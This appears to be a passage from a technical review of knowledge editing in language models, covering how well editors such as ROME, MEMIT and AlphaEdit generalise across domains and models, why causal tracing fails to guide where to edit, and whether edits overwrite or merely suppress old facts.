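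Testing edits only on questions a model got wrong also makes it harder to measure how well the edits generalise, because the model may already answer another wording correctly. Huang and colleagues found that unedited models that had failed every original question still answered some rephrased, multiple-choice and reversed questions about the same facts correctly. Edited models' scores on these questions should therefore be compared with the unedited models' scores rather than with zero. GRACE had the best efficacy of the seven methods, meaning accuracy on the original questions, but it did worse on the other questions than no editing.

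### Subject areas

Most editing datasets also cover few kinds of fact. *UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws on about 2,400 Wikidata relations, compared with about 34 in CounterFact. It has 311,000 entries from 25 domains, including biology, chemistry and computer science. Each entry contains an edit, a question whose answer the edit should change and one whose answer it should not.

Success on the edited fact varied little between domains, but success on related questions tended to be higher in the natural sciences and humanities than in the social and applied sciences. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models saw more text about those higher-scoring domains in training. The related questions in those domains may also have been easier to begin with. Unedited models already answered 28% to 52% of all related questions correctly, so comparing the effect of editing across domains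 requires an unedited score for each one.

Some editors need training, and their results depend on the domain they were trained on. SERAC uses a second model to answer questions about edited facts. When trained on one domain, it worked best in that domain and reasonably well in similar ones. For example, a version trained on chemistry did well on biology. But every version trained on a single domain handled related questions much worse than one trained on broader data.

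Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, used multiple-choice questions to test AlphaEdit on biology, economics, history and physics. History was consistently the hardest to update, and sometimes its accuracy hardly changed even with many training samples. This is difficult to reconcile with the UNIEDIT results, in which the humanities did relatively well, though the two studies measure different things. *KnowledgeSmith* also covers only four domains, and GPT-4o generated the facts and the hierarchy that connects them, so the history result may reflect the particular facts used. Researchers would need to test several independently built sets of history facts to show that history as a field resists editing.

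In one comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, editing with ten samples reached 25% accuracy, while two other methods reached 16.7%. The paper counts this as an advantage for editing, but guessing among four options would also give 25%. The reported values of 12.5%, 16.7% and 25% match 3, 4 and 6 correct answers out of 24, so the test may have been very small.

### The same editor in another model

Results can differ more between models than between domains. The table shows how often, in percent, models gave exactly the new answer in Liu and colleagues' experiments after 2,000 edits in batches of 100. RECT, EMMET and MEMIT-LTI are later locate-then-edit methods.

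| | CounterFact, Llama-3-8B | CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B | Wiki-Counterfact, Llama-3-8B | Wiki-Counterfact, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 98.2 | 93.4 | 77.5 | 58.0 |
| RECT | 98.4 | 93.5 | 76.6 | 61.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 86.0 | 65.4 | 42.0 |
| EMMET | 97.0 | 87.5 | 65.1 | 10.8 |
| MEMIT-LTI | 97.7 | 65.0 | 69.8 | 6.4 |

On Wiki-Counterfact, all nine methods that Liu and colleagues tested did worse on Qwen than on Llama. Seven lost between 15 and 23 points, EMMET lost 54 and MEMIT-LTI lost 63. Tests on Llama alone would have put EMMET level with AlphaEdit and MEMIT-LTI ahead of both.

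EMMET and MEMIT-LTI may have done badly on Qwen only because they were poorly tuned for it. Liu and colleagues took the layers to edit from a public code library and reported no separate tuning for each model, and settings that work well on Llama may work badly on Qwen.

There is direct evidence that something other than the model affected MEMIT-LTI's score on Qwen. Under the more lenient probability rule, one of the paper's tables gives its score on Qwen and Wiki-Counterfact as 60.5%, and another gives 94.9%. The two tables differ for this method on all four datasets but match for the other methods wherever both report a score. The most likely explanation is that the scores came from two runs with different settings or code. If the higher figure is right, MEMIT-LTI did slightly better on Qwen than on Llama, where it scored 92.8%. EMMET's scores match in the two tables, at 62.6% on Qwen and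 92.4% on Llama, so its drop is more credible.

The number of edits is another possible cause. All of these scores were measured after 20 batches, so an editor could work well on Qwen at first and then deteriorate faster than it does on Llama. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports efficacy of 100% for both ROME and MEMIT on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and at least 97% for AlphaEdit. That model is larger and the questions were different, but the result makes it unlikely that Qwen2.5 models are simply hard to edit. Researchers could test the remaining explanations by tuning every editor on every model with the same budget and a separate set of facts, then scoring the models after the first batch as well as the last.

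Other comparisons show no consistent trend from older models to newer ones. With MEMIT and 120 CounterFact edits, Cao and colleagues obtained 81% efficacy on GPT-2 XL and 100% on LLaMA2-7B. In Chen and colleagues' tests, ROME's success on the edited fact was 92% on GPT-2 XL, 99% on GPT-J and 76% on Llama-3.1-8B. Its edits raised scores on questions that depend on the edited fact by 8 points on GPT-2 XL and 12 on GPT-J, but not on Llama, where the edited model scored 51.4% and the unedited model 51.8%.

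Damage to other answers also varies by model. Huang and colleagues ranked seven methods by how many unrelated answers each preserved, and LoRA came second on Llama2-7B but second to last on Mistral-7B. When they repeatedly told the edited models that their answers were wrong, facts edited with ROME and MEMIT held up through ten rounds on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B but not on Llama2-7B.

A change in training data alone can reverse the effect of model depth on editing success. When Takahashi and colleagues increased the depth of their models from 6 layers to 24, ROME's success on paraphrases fell from 96% to 45% in the even world but rose from 88% to 93% in the uneven world. The architectures and the editor were the same in both worlds, and only the facts in the training text differed.

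Most of this evidence comes from open models with about 1 to 14 billion weights, partly because researchers can only edit models whose weights they have. Luo and colleagues tested 13 models with 1 to 123 billion weights. In the Llama 3 family, the small models changed after a few samples, while the large ones needed more but kept more of their other answers. This is evidence against assuming that results from small models hold for larger ones. But it covers only one editing method, and the leading commercial models of 2026 differ from all of these models in more than size.

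### What it means for a mechanism to recur

A researcher could predict an edit's effects in an untested model with more confidence if that model were known to store facts in the same way as a tested one. Trott points out that the meaning of "the same way" is unclear. He describes a model instance by its architecture, initial weights and training data, all of which can differ. He proposes five respects in which a mechanism found in one instance might correspond to one in another. The examples in the table apply these five respects to the hypothesis that feed-forward blocks supply facts about a named person.

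| Kind of correspondence | What the models share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job | Both models have blocks that turn a name into facts about the person |
| Positional | Where those components are | In both, the blocks are about a third of the way through the layers |
| Developmental | When they appear in training | The blocks begin to supply facts after a similar amount of text |
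| Relational | How they interact with other components | Attention in later layers copies the facts to the end of the prompt |
| Configurational | Their geometry in the weights or activations | Keys for people's names occupy a corresponding region |

Two models might both use feed-forward blocks to recall facts but do so at different depths. An editor could then work on both only if it targeted different layers in each. Published studies already use different layers for different models. Cao and colleagues got their best MEMIT results from layers 13 to 17 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and from layers 4 to 8 of LLaMA2-7B, which has 32. The LLaMA2-7B range is earlier both by layer number and as a share of the model's depth. These ranges were chosen for their editing results, so they show where edits work, but not necessarily where the models store facts.

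Trott tested two of the five kinds of correspondence on a much simpler mechanism, attention heads that look at the previous token. An attention head is a component that decides how much each token draws on the ones before it. He used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released copies trained from different random starting weights, along with snapshots from throughout training. He took nine copies at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and ran them on ten English stories. For a sentence of n tokens, a head's score was

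R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1)

where A(i, i − 1) is the share of token i's attention that goes to the token before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last.

In all four sizes, strong previous-token heads consistently emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. Larger models developed these heads somewhat earlier and more steeply, and their strongest heads reached higher scores. The heads' position varied much more than their timing, both between copies of one size and between sizes.

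This was an easy test, since all the models had the same general design and training data. The 95% is also less precise than it sounds, because the score rises sharply in every model and one curve can fit well even if the rise begins at 500 steps in some and 2,000 in others. Trott notes that the attention pattern alone does not prove what a head does. Still, if position varies between models that differ only in their random starting weights, a layer number found in one model is a weak basis for choosing where to edit another.

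### From one edit to thousands

Many editing studies test each edit on a fresh copy of the model, but a deployed model would accumulate edits. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, used ROME and MEMIT to make long series of edits. The models slowly lost earlier edits and some of their ability on other tasks, then lost both abruptly. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested four editing methods on three models and eight kinds of general task, and also found damage well beyond the edited facts.

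The gradual part happens because keys overlap. Suppose that, in the earlier two-dimensional example, the first edit used the key (1, 0) and the second used (0.8, 0.6). The second edit would then change the first fact's output 80% as much as it changes the output for its own fact.

In a simple model, each later edit moves an earlier fact's output by a small distance s. If the directions are unrelated, the total shift after n edits is about s√n, so a fact that can tolerate a shift of m lasts for about (m/s)² edits. If all the shifts point the same way, the total is sn and the fact lasts for only m/s edits. With m = 50s, the fact lasts for about 2,500 edits in the first case and 50 in the second. A result after 100 edits is therefore weak evidence of what happens after 10,000 unless we know how the shifts add up.

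Editors can reduce the interference by adding the keys of earlier edits to the set they protect. In the example, C then becomes the identity matrix plus a term for (1, 0). Adding that key once reduces the shift in the first fact from 80% to 59% of the second edit's change, and giving it nine times that weight reduces the shift to 19%. But with the higher weight, the output for an unprotected key at (0, 1) shifts by 142% of the second edit's change, compared with 60% without protection. Real models have thousands of dimensions in which to absorb this effect, but each protected fact uses up some of that capacity.

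Differences between versions of the same method can have a large effect on published results. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, MEMIT scored about 66% on CounterFact after 2,000 edits to Llama 3. Liu and colleagues copied most of that set-up but added protection for earlier edits to every method they tested, and their version of MEMIT scored 99.6% under the same probability rule. The statement "MEMIT fails after 2,000 edits" would therefore describe a particular version of MEMIT.

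The success of some methods depends even more on the number of edits. IKE, which puts new facts in the prompt, scored at least 93.5% on the edited fact in Chen and colleagues' main tests, but Park and colleagues found that IKE and MEND succeeded on 0% to 1% of 1,000 edits. Park and colleagues also used stricter scoring, so the number of edits may not explain the whole difference.

Newer editors have much higher limits. UltraEdit reported good results after a million edits, which is strong evidence against a fixed ceiling of a few thousand, but only for the behaviour it measured. In earlier multiple-choice tests, UltraEdit's edits often failed to change which answer a model chose. A model may therefore retain many edits even if each has a narrow effect.

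Luo and colleagues argue that a model's answers become inconsistent once the amount of new data exceeds its capacity. As they increased the data from 1 to 10,000 samples, accuracy on direct questions levelled off or fell, while accuracy on reversed questions stayed high. They interpret this as a sign that contradictory knowledge survived. But even a single ROME edit works in only one direction, and AlphaEdit works in a similar way, so reversed answers could stay the same for reasons unrelated to capacity. There may also be fewer distinct facts than samples, because the dataset includes several wordings of the same fact.

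### Edits that disable the model

In long runs with ROME, a single edit could suddenly ruin a model that had still worked after many others. Researchers called these disabling edits. The cause turned out to be neither the method nor the way models store particular facts, though it had looked like one of these because some facts seemed impossible to edit without breaking the model.

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the collapses to an irregularity in the code. ROME's formula calls for the averaged key k∗ throughout, but the original code used it in only one part of the update and took the key from the plain prompt, without any added context, in another. If a is the average key and b the plain one, the code computed

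W′ = W + L(C⁻¹a)ᵀ, where L = (v∗ − Wb) / ((C⁻¹a)ᵀb)

When a and b are similar, this hardly matters. But suppose C is the identity matrix, a = (1, 0) and b = (0.1, 1). The denominator is then only 0.1, so L is ten times the gap between the old and new values. On the plain prompt, the output is exactly v∗, as intended. But when the name appears in the average context, the output moves by ten times the gap, and the outputs for other keys that overlap with a also move by a large amount. The edit can therefore pass the efficacy test while severely damaging the model.

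*The Fall of ROME* (2024), a separate study, explains why only some subjects caused collapse. In most collapses, the subject was the first token of the prompt. Language models process the first token of a text very differently from later ones, so the plain key for such a subject has little in common with keys from prompts where other words come first. "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" avoids this problem because her name comes later. Whether an edit caused collapse therefore depended partly on how the prompt was worded, not just on the fact being edited.

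The corrected version, r-ROME, uses the average key throughout. With it, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli no longer saw these collapses in long series of edits. The correction does not stop keys from overlapping, so gradual interference can still occur.

Standard scores may not show which version of a method a study used. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, ROME and r-ROME have identical efficacy, paraphrase and specificity scores on all three sets of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct results. Such tests can easily miss a rare failure. When a single edit breaks a model, researchers should check the size of the weight change and repeat the edit with a second implementation before blaming the method or the fact.

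## Evidence from locating where a fact is stored

ROME edits a layer chosen with causal tracing, a method for finding the internal states that most affect a model's answer. Edits at the layers that causal tracing identified worked well, and many readers took the two results together as proof that those layers store the facts.

### How causal tracing works

Causal tracing runs a model three times on one prompt. Meng and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

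1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers record the hidden state of every token at every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model no longer has a clear subject, so the probability of "Seattle" usually falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but reset one hidden state, at one token and one layer, to its value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual from this mixture.

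Two differences summarise the result:

total effect = P(Seattle, clean) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

indirect effect = P(Seattle, restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

Suppose the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 90% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 50% after one state is restored. The total effect is 80 percentage points and the indirect effect of that state is 40, so restoring it recovers half of the lost probability.

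Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the average total effect was 18.6 points. The indirect effect was high in the last layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, since the model forms its answer there. The new finding was a second peak much earlier, at the last token of the subject's name, where restoring the state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward outputs at that token had effects of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

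Another experiment restored a hidden state while holding the feed-forward blocks at that token to their corrupted outputs. Restored states in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. This is good evidence that the answer depends on how the middle feed-forward blocks process the subject.

Meng and colleagues concluded that these blocks recall facts about the subject. They tested this by running ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and they carried over to paraphrases best at around layer 18, close to the peak found by tracing. Meng and colleagues based their claim that the blocks store facts on this agreement between the editing and tracing results.

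This argument has two gaps. First, a hidden state contains everything that earlier layers have written, so a high indirect effect shows that information about the answer is present at that point, but not which weights supplied it. Second, the tracing and editing results are both averages over many facts, so they could peak in the same layers even if tracing a particular fact did not help in deciding where to edit it.

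### A test on individual facts

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, looked for a link between localization and editing in individual facts. They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact through the model's 28 layers, restoring feed-forward outputs in five neighbouring layers at a time, and scored each layer by the largest effect at any token. They then edited the same facts with ROME at nine layers between the first and the last.

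Their measure of success, the rewrite score, is the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit. Yet ROME's average rewrite score at layer 6, its default for GPT-J, was 99%. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of editing it there was slightly negative, at −0.13, though it should have been positive if tracing were a good guide to where to edit. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

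The researchers also used regression to predict the rewrite score from the choice of layer, from the tracing effect, and from both together, with a separate slope for each layer. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, which is 0.1 percentage points more than the layer alone.

Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the contrast between the last layer and all the others. ROME averaged above 96% at every layer except the last, where an edit to the subject can hardly work because no later attention layer can carry the new value to the end of the prompt. This contrast left little variation for the tracing effect to explain. The paraphrase scores are a fairer test because the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of their variation. Adding the tracing effect raised this to just 30.3%.

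Hase and colleagues tried four more editing tasks, including erasing the true answer and strengthening it, to test whether knowing where a fact is stored helps with some other kind of edit. "Fact forcing" resembles causal tracing most closely, because the edit has to make the model give the true answer when noise is added to the subject. The table shows the percentage of variation in the rewrite score that each regression explained. Fine-tuning here changes five neighbouring layers.

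| Task | ROME, layer | ROME, tracing | ROME, both | Fine-tuning, layer | Fine-tuning, tracing | Fine-tuning, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | 94.7 | 1.6 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 5.5 | 77.7 |
| Produce the corrupted run's answer | 29.4 | 1.7 | 31.0 | 75.1 | 4.5 | 75.2 |
| Erase the true answer | 85.7 | 1.9 | 85.8 | 69.8 | 2.5 | 70.0 |
| Strengthen the true answer | 88.0 | 2.0 | 88.0 | 42.4 | 1.0 | 43.6 |
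| Fact forcing | 42.2 | 0.4 | 42.5 | 63.4 | 10.0 | 66.6 |

The largest gain from tracing in any combination of task and method was 3.2 points, for fact forcing with fine-tuning. That gain is statistically significant but too small to help anyone choose a layer.

The main result held on zsRE, on GPT-2 XL, with a ten-layer window, and when the tracing effect came only from the subject's last token. It also held for another localisation method, which sets feed-forward outputs to zero and measures how much of the answer's probability is lost. Because facts might be spread so widely that every edit hits part of them, a further check looked at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing still added only 0.2 points for these facts.

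### What the test rules out

For these two models and these kinds of edit, researchers cannot use causal tracing to choose which layer to edit for a given fact. A successful edit is therefore also poor evidence for a tracing result. Suppose an edit succeeds 99% of the time at a layer that stores the fact and 97% of the time at one that does not. A success then multiplies the odds that the layer stores the fact by 99/97, or about 1.02. Many earlier localisation studies checked their results with this kind of edit.

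Hase and colleagues still accept that tracing helped reveal the role of early and middle feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token, and that ROME works better on average at that token than at others. They note that nobody had tested this choice of token on individual facts. Their experiments do not rule out that the traced layers store facts.

The paper often says that edits work in layers where the fact is not stored, but this assumes that tracing finds where the fact is stored. If it does not, the experiments show only that two measurements disagree. The paper is more careful when it says that tracing tests where the model's representations carry information, while editing tests where an intervention can best change the answer.

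### Why a layer can control a fact without storing it

Suppose three layers contribute to a model's preference for "French" over "English" as Darrieux's mother tongue. Layer 12 adds 2, layer 15 adds 2 and layer 18 adds 1. Later layers use the sum, which is 5, and the model answers "French" whenever the sum is positive. An edit that adds −8 at layer 6 brings the sum to −3, so the model answers "English".

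Layer 6 is sufficient for control, because changing it alone changes the answer. It was not necessary for the original answer, because it contributed nothing to that answer. It is also not the only layer where an edit would work, since adding −8 at layer 9 would have worked just as well. The edit leaves all three contributions to "French" in place.

Tests of necessity can mislead too. Removing layer 12 leaves a total of 3, and the model still answers "French". A researcher who removed one layer at a time would find that no single layer was necessary, although the three together hold the fact. In real models, each layer's contribution depends on the output of earlier layers, so the contributions do not simply add up, but the same problem can arise.

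ROME's formula leads to the same conclusion. It makes the edited matrix map the key k∗ to v∗ whatever the matrix contained before, even random numbers. The edit's success therefore depends on whether later layers respond to v∗ and whether the key is distinctive enough, and neither requires the old matrix to have held the fact.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. This resembles the earlier conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any middle layer could store a fact equally well. However, one of the two papers cites evidence that swapping layers changes a model's behaviour very little, while the other cites evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage. Both findings could be right if neighbouring layers are much easier to swap than distant ones.

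### Directions that work although the model does not use them

Locating a fact more precisely than a whole layer may not solve the problem. In activation patching, researchers run a model on one prompt and insert activations from another. If inserting a block's activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" makes the model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris", the block seems to matter for recalling the city. Subspace patching replaces the activation along only one or a few directions, to try to isolate a single feature.

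Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a patch can change the answer through a direction that the model does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network that turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output is always x, which reaches it only through h₃. The value h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is zero for every input. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying the value of h₃ would have given the same output, but this patch left h₃ unchanged and instead made h₂ nonzero, using the difference in h₁ between the two inputs.

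In GPT-2 Small, the second matrix in each feed-forward block maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its input cannot affect its output. Makelov and colleagues studied sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then gives something to someone, whom the model should name as Mary. Patching one direction in the layer-8 feed-forward block reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of that direction that could not affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the entire block slightly strengthened the preference for the right name.

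The same pattern appeared with facts. One-dimensional patches made the model give another landmark's city, but removing the invisible part or patching the whole block eliminated the effect.

The connection with knowledge editing comes from comparing what each intervention adds to a block's output. For an activation x,

rank-one edit: (b · x) a

patch from x′ along v: (v · x′ − v · x) Wv

Here a and b are the column and the row that the edit multiplies together. Each expression is a fixed direction multiplied by a number that depends on x. For the patch to imitate a ROME edit, Wv must point along a, and v · x must vary in the same way as −b · x. In GPT-2 XL, at least 4,800 dimensions have no effect on W's output. Changing v along these dimensions leaves Wv unchanged, which gives a lot of freedom to match b.

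A true patch cannot match a ROME edit, because using a v of length one and an activation from a real prompt limits its size too much. Makelov and colleagues therefore let v have any length and replaced the other prompt's activation with zeros. With these changes, the intervention closely matched ROME in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. Without the invisible part of v, every rewrite score was below 0.001. The equivalence is closer in the reverse direction, since for any one-dimensional patch between two prompts there is a rank-one edit that changes the block's output at the patched token in exactly the same way. In their tests, the patch and the edit led to nearly the same predictions.

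Normally dormant pathways could plausibly explain why ROME works in so many layers. The evidence shows that an edit can succeed through such a pathway, but not that any particular ROME edit did so at a layer without the fact. The claim that these pathways are common rests on theoretical arguments and experiments with two tasks. In the task with names, the researchers could still find an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random ones, which could not have stored anything the model had learned.

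Calling the directions illusory also depends on a view of how the model works. A block might contain two useful signals that normally cancel out, and a patch might separate them. Makelov and colleagues consider this less likely, partly because of the result with random weights, but they cannot rule it out. For comparison, they found a direction in the full hidden state after layer 8 that passed the same checks. Patching it more than cancelled the model's preference for the right name, and removing the part that the relevant attention heads could not read made little difference. Subspace patching can therefore find a real feature, provided that researchers run these checks.

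### Neurons for grammar

Other researchers have tried to trace facts to individual neurons, which are single numbers in the long vector inside a feed-forward block. Dai and colleagues (2022) reported that each fact depended on two to five "knowledge neurons". In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar, which few people would describe as a list of stored facts.

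In BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, the search found one neuron for the singular "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". It found the plural neuron for every plural pair of determiner and noun. Switching that neuron off made other plural words such as "several" less likely. But it also affected "scattered", which usually appears with plurals but can describe a singular noun.

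The number of neurons is small partly because the search adjusts its threshold until it finds between two and five. The threshold is more informative than the count, because it is the share of prompts for which the search must identify the same neuron. It ranged from 62% to 78% for several tests of grammar and from 52% to 81% for a selection of factual relations. By this measure, grammar was about as localised as facts.

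The neurons also had little effect on the answers. In the grammar tests, switching them off changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite success rates between 1.7% and 47.9%, depending on the model and dataset. Causal tracing did not cleanly separate facts from grammar either, because the early and late peaks were missing for grammar but also for many factual prompts.

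These results are a good reason not to conclude from a sharp localisation result that a model has a special store of facts. Niu and colleagues go further and argue that feed-forward blocks hold patterns of word use that do not amount to knowledge. They show that after ROME changed GPT-2 XL's answer for the capital of Canada to Rome, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" for "toothache", the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". But reversed and reworded subjects have different keys, so ROME would probably fail to change the answers for them even if the original weights did hold the fact, which makes these failures better evidence about ROME than about what the model had stored.

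### When the location may matter more

Changing an answer and removing the old fact are different goals, and location could matter much more for removal. In the numerical example, an edit at layer 6 outweighed the preference for "French" without changing the contributions from layers 12, 15 and 18 that produced it. If further training cancelled the edit's −8, the old answer would return. Removing those three contributions would be harder to undo.

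Some evidence suggests that this kind of suppression happens in practice. Iofinova and Alistarh (2026), in *Behemoth*, describe a well-known attempt to make a model forget the Harry Potter books. A later audit found that creative prompts could still retrieve much of the knowledge. They also cite researchers who recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge by translating the prompts into another language.

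*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues for using localisation in such cases to make knowledge edits and removal more robust. This is compatible with the negative result on tracing. Hase and colleagues scored erasure by how far the true answer's probability fell, so an edit that merely hid the answer could score well. Their study also covered methods that locate facts by restoring or deleting activations, and a method that identifies what each component does might be a better guide to where to edit.

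To show that localisation improves removal, a study should make equally large changes at the located components, at randomly chosen ones, and at the layers that work best on average. The last comparison is essential because Hase and colleagues found that always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than editing the layer where tracing located each fact. The study should then try to recover the fact by rephrasing the question and by retraining.

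### Small models with known facts

Like Takahashi and colleagues, Iofinova and Alistarh trained small models on invented facts. Their basic data set has 120,000 subjects, each with six relations, and 400 possible objects for each relation. Every token has a single role, so a subject never shares a token with a relation or an object. The model has 31 million weights and six layers, and it learns about 95% of the 720,000 facts.

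Researchers changed single facts, groups of ten facts, and whole relations, using ROME and several kinds of fine-tuning. Editing only some of the layers often worked better than editing all of them. The best choice of layers varied with the editing method and the size of the change. This would be surprising if each fact had one location that any good edit had to reach. Activation patching had limited use for choosing layers, consistent with the GPT-J findings. It was difficult to make the model forget an entire relation without severely damaging its other answers.

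Iofinova and Alistarh describe their approach as trading realism for precision. They can check an edit against every other fact in the data, but their model has far fewer layers than GPT-J, and most of its facts are unconnected. Real subjects also resemble one another in meaning, which probably affects how their keys interfere. The researchers know exactly which facts the model was trained on, but not where it stores them. Synthetic data can show whether a localisation method predicts good edits, but checking whether it finds the true location requires a model with a known mechanism.

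### Scoring a whole mechanism

Some researchers address the weaknesses of single-layer methods by looking for circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together perform a task. They usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's output when they replace all signals from outside the circuit. They may replace these signals with activations from another prompt (resampling), average activations, or zeros.

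Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the better of two circuits of the same size gets the higher faithfulness score. They used four tasks in pretrained models and ten in partly synthetic models whose mechanisms were known. For each task, they started from a reference circuit and swapped some of its components for others. They counted a circuit as better if it matched the full model's answers more often on new prompts. They call it misranking when the worse circuit scores higher on faithfulness.

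With resampling, the score misranked 4% to 8% of pairs of altered circuits in the pretrained models and 1% to 16% in the partly synthetic ones. With zero replacement, it misranked 53% in a task that involves comparing years, which is no better than chance. In one of the partly synthetic models, zero replacement misranked 72% of the pairs that included the reference circuit. In these pairs, the higher-scoring circuit agreed with the full model 61 percentage points less often, on average. Among circuits found by four automated search methods in the pretrained models, the score misranked 13% to 24% of pairs even with resampling.

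Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to the replacements, which give the remaining components inputs unlike those they normally receive. Restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of 100 misrankings. They had selected these 100 cases, so the result shows that unusual inputs can cause misranking, but not how often they do. The comparison also favours resampling, because the test on new prompts used resampling too. Some disagreements are harmless, since the score compares full probability distributions while the test compares only answers. With resampling, the worse circuit's rate of agreement with the full model was often only a point or two lower.

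The four tasks in pretrained models do not involve recalling facts about named subjects, so these error rates cannot be applied directly to knowledge editing. But causal tracing also creates an artificial context by putting one clean state among corrupted ones, and a state could have a high effect partly because it works well in that mixture. Meng and colleagues report that their results held under different kinds of noise, so this is less likely to explain the average pattern. A researcher tracing a single fact should still repeat the measurement with another kind of corruption before treating the peak as a property of that fact.

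## Evidence from inside the edited model

The standard scores cannot show whether an edit has removed a model's association between Darrieux and "French" or only outweighed it. Editing researchers call these overwriting and suppression. The difference matters most when an edit is meant to remove private or dangerous information, because other people may be able to recover suppressed information.

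A ROME edit replaces the value for Darrieux in one layer, but if other layers also helped to produce "French", the edit may only suppress the fact in the model as a whole.

### One mask for thousands of edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, argue that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts, and do so in much the same way for every fact. Their main evidence is a binary mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the edited matrix. Multiplying the matrix by the mask, entry by entry, keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. If each edit depended on its own set of weights, a mask trained on some edits should fail to undo others.

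The researchers made 3,000 separate ROME edits, using CounterFact facts from ten relations, and trained a single mask on all the edited matrices. They trained it to make the old answer at least 20 times as probable as the new one, delete no more than about 10% of the weights, and keep the model's output close to the unedited model's. They then applied the mask to 1,700 new edits from the same relations. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once, trained a mask on one edited layer, and tested it on a model with 1,000 different edits.

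All figures in the table are percentages. "Old answer preferred" means that the old answer is more probable than the new one, which was true of at most 7.2% of edits before masking.

| | Weights deleted in the masked layer | Old answer preferred, training edits | Old answer preferred, held-out edits | Unedited model's top prediction restored, held-out edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 83 | 82 | 77 |
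| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0 | 90 | 79 | 72 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 87 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 82 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8 | 87 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9 | 88 | 70 | 60 |

These masks undo most edits to subjects they were not trained on, although the 19-point drop for ROME on Qwen suggests that its mask is partly fitted to the training edits. The masks do not fully restore the original model. ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and the mask lowered it only to 25.7.

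In another experiment, the researchers kept the mask in place while editing with ROME. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%, which they take as proof that edits depend on the weights that the mask deletes.

### Checking the mask against controls

The 82% for ROME on GPT-2 XL needs a baseline. The unedited GPT-2 XL gives the true answer the higher probability on only 78% of CounterFact records, so a perfect reversal would score about 78% on the dataset as a whole. The ten relations in this study may be easier than average, but the paper does not give the unedited model's score on them. It also does not mention checking that the model had learned the facts before it was edited. Before the edits, GPT-2 XL gave the old answers an average probability of only 4.5%, so for many of these facts there may have been little knowledge to suppress.

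The held-out edits also resemble the training edits in their old answers, not only in their relations. The 1,700 test facts have only 204 different old answers, and the training facts have 236. A mask could therefore score well by favouring common answers, such as "French" for mother tongues, without restoring anything about the individual subjects. The paper's appendix partly addresses this with 1,000 ROME edits from ten new relations. The old answer won in 77% of cases on GPT-2 XL and 59% on LLaMA-3.2, and the appendix gives no result for Qwen. The GPT-2 XL result is good evidence that the mask works beyond its training relations. The LLaMA result is much weaker evidence, since in a model with no information about a fact, the old answer might still win about half the time.

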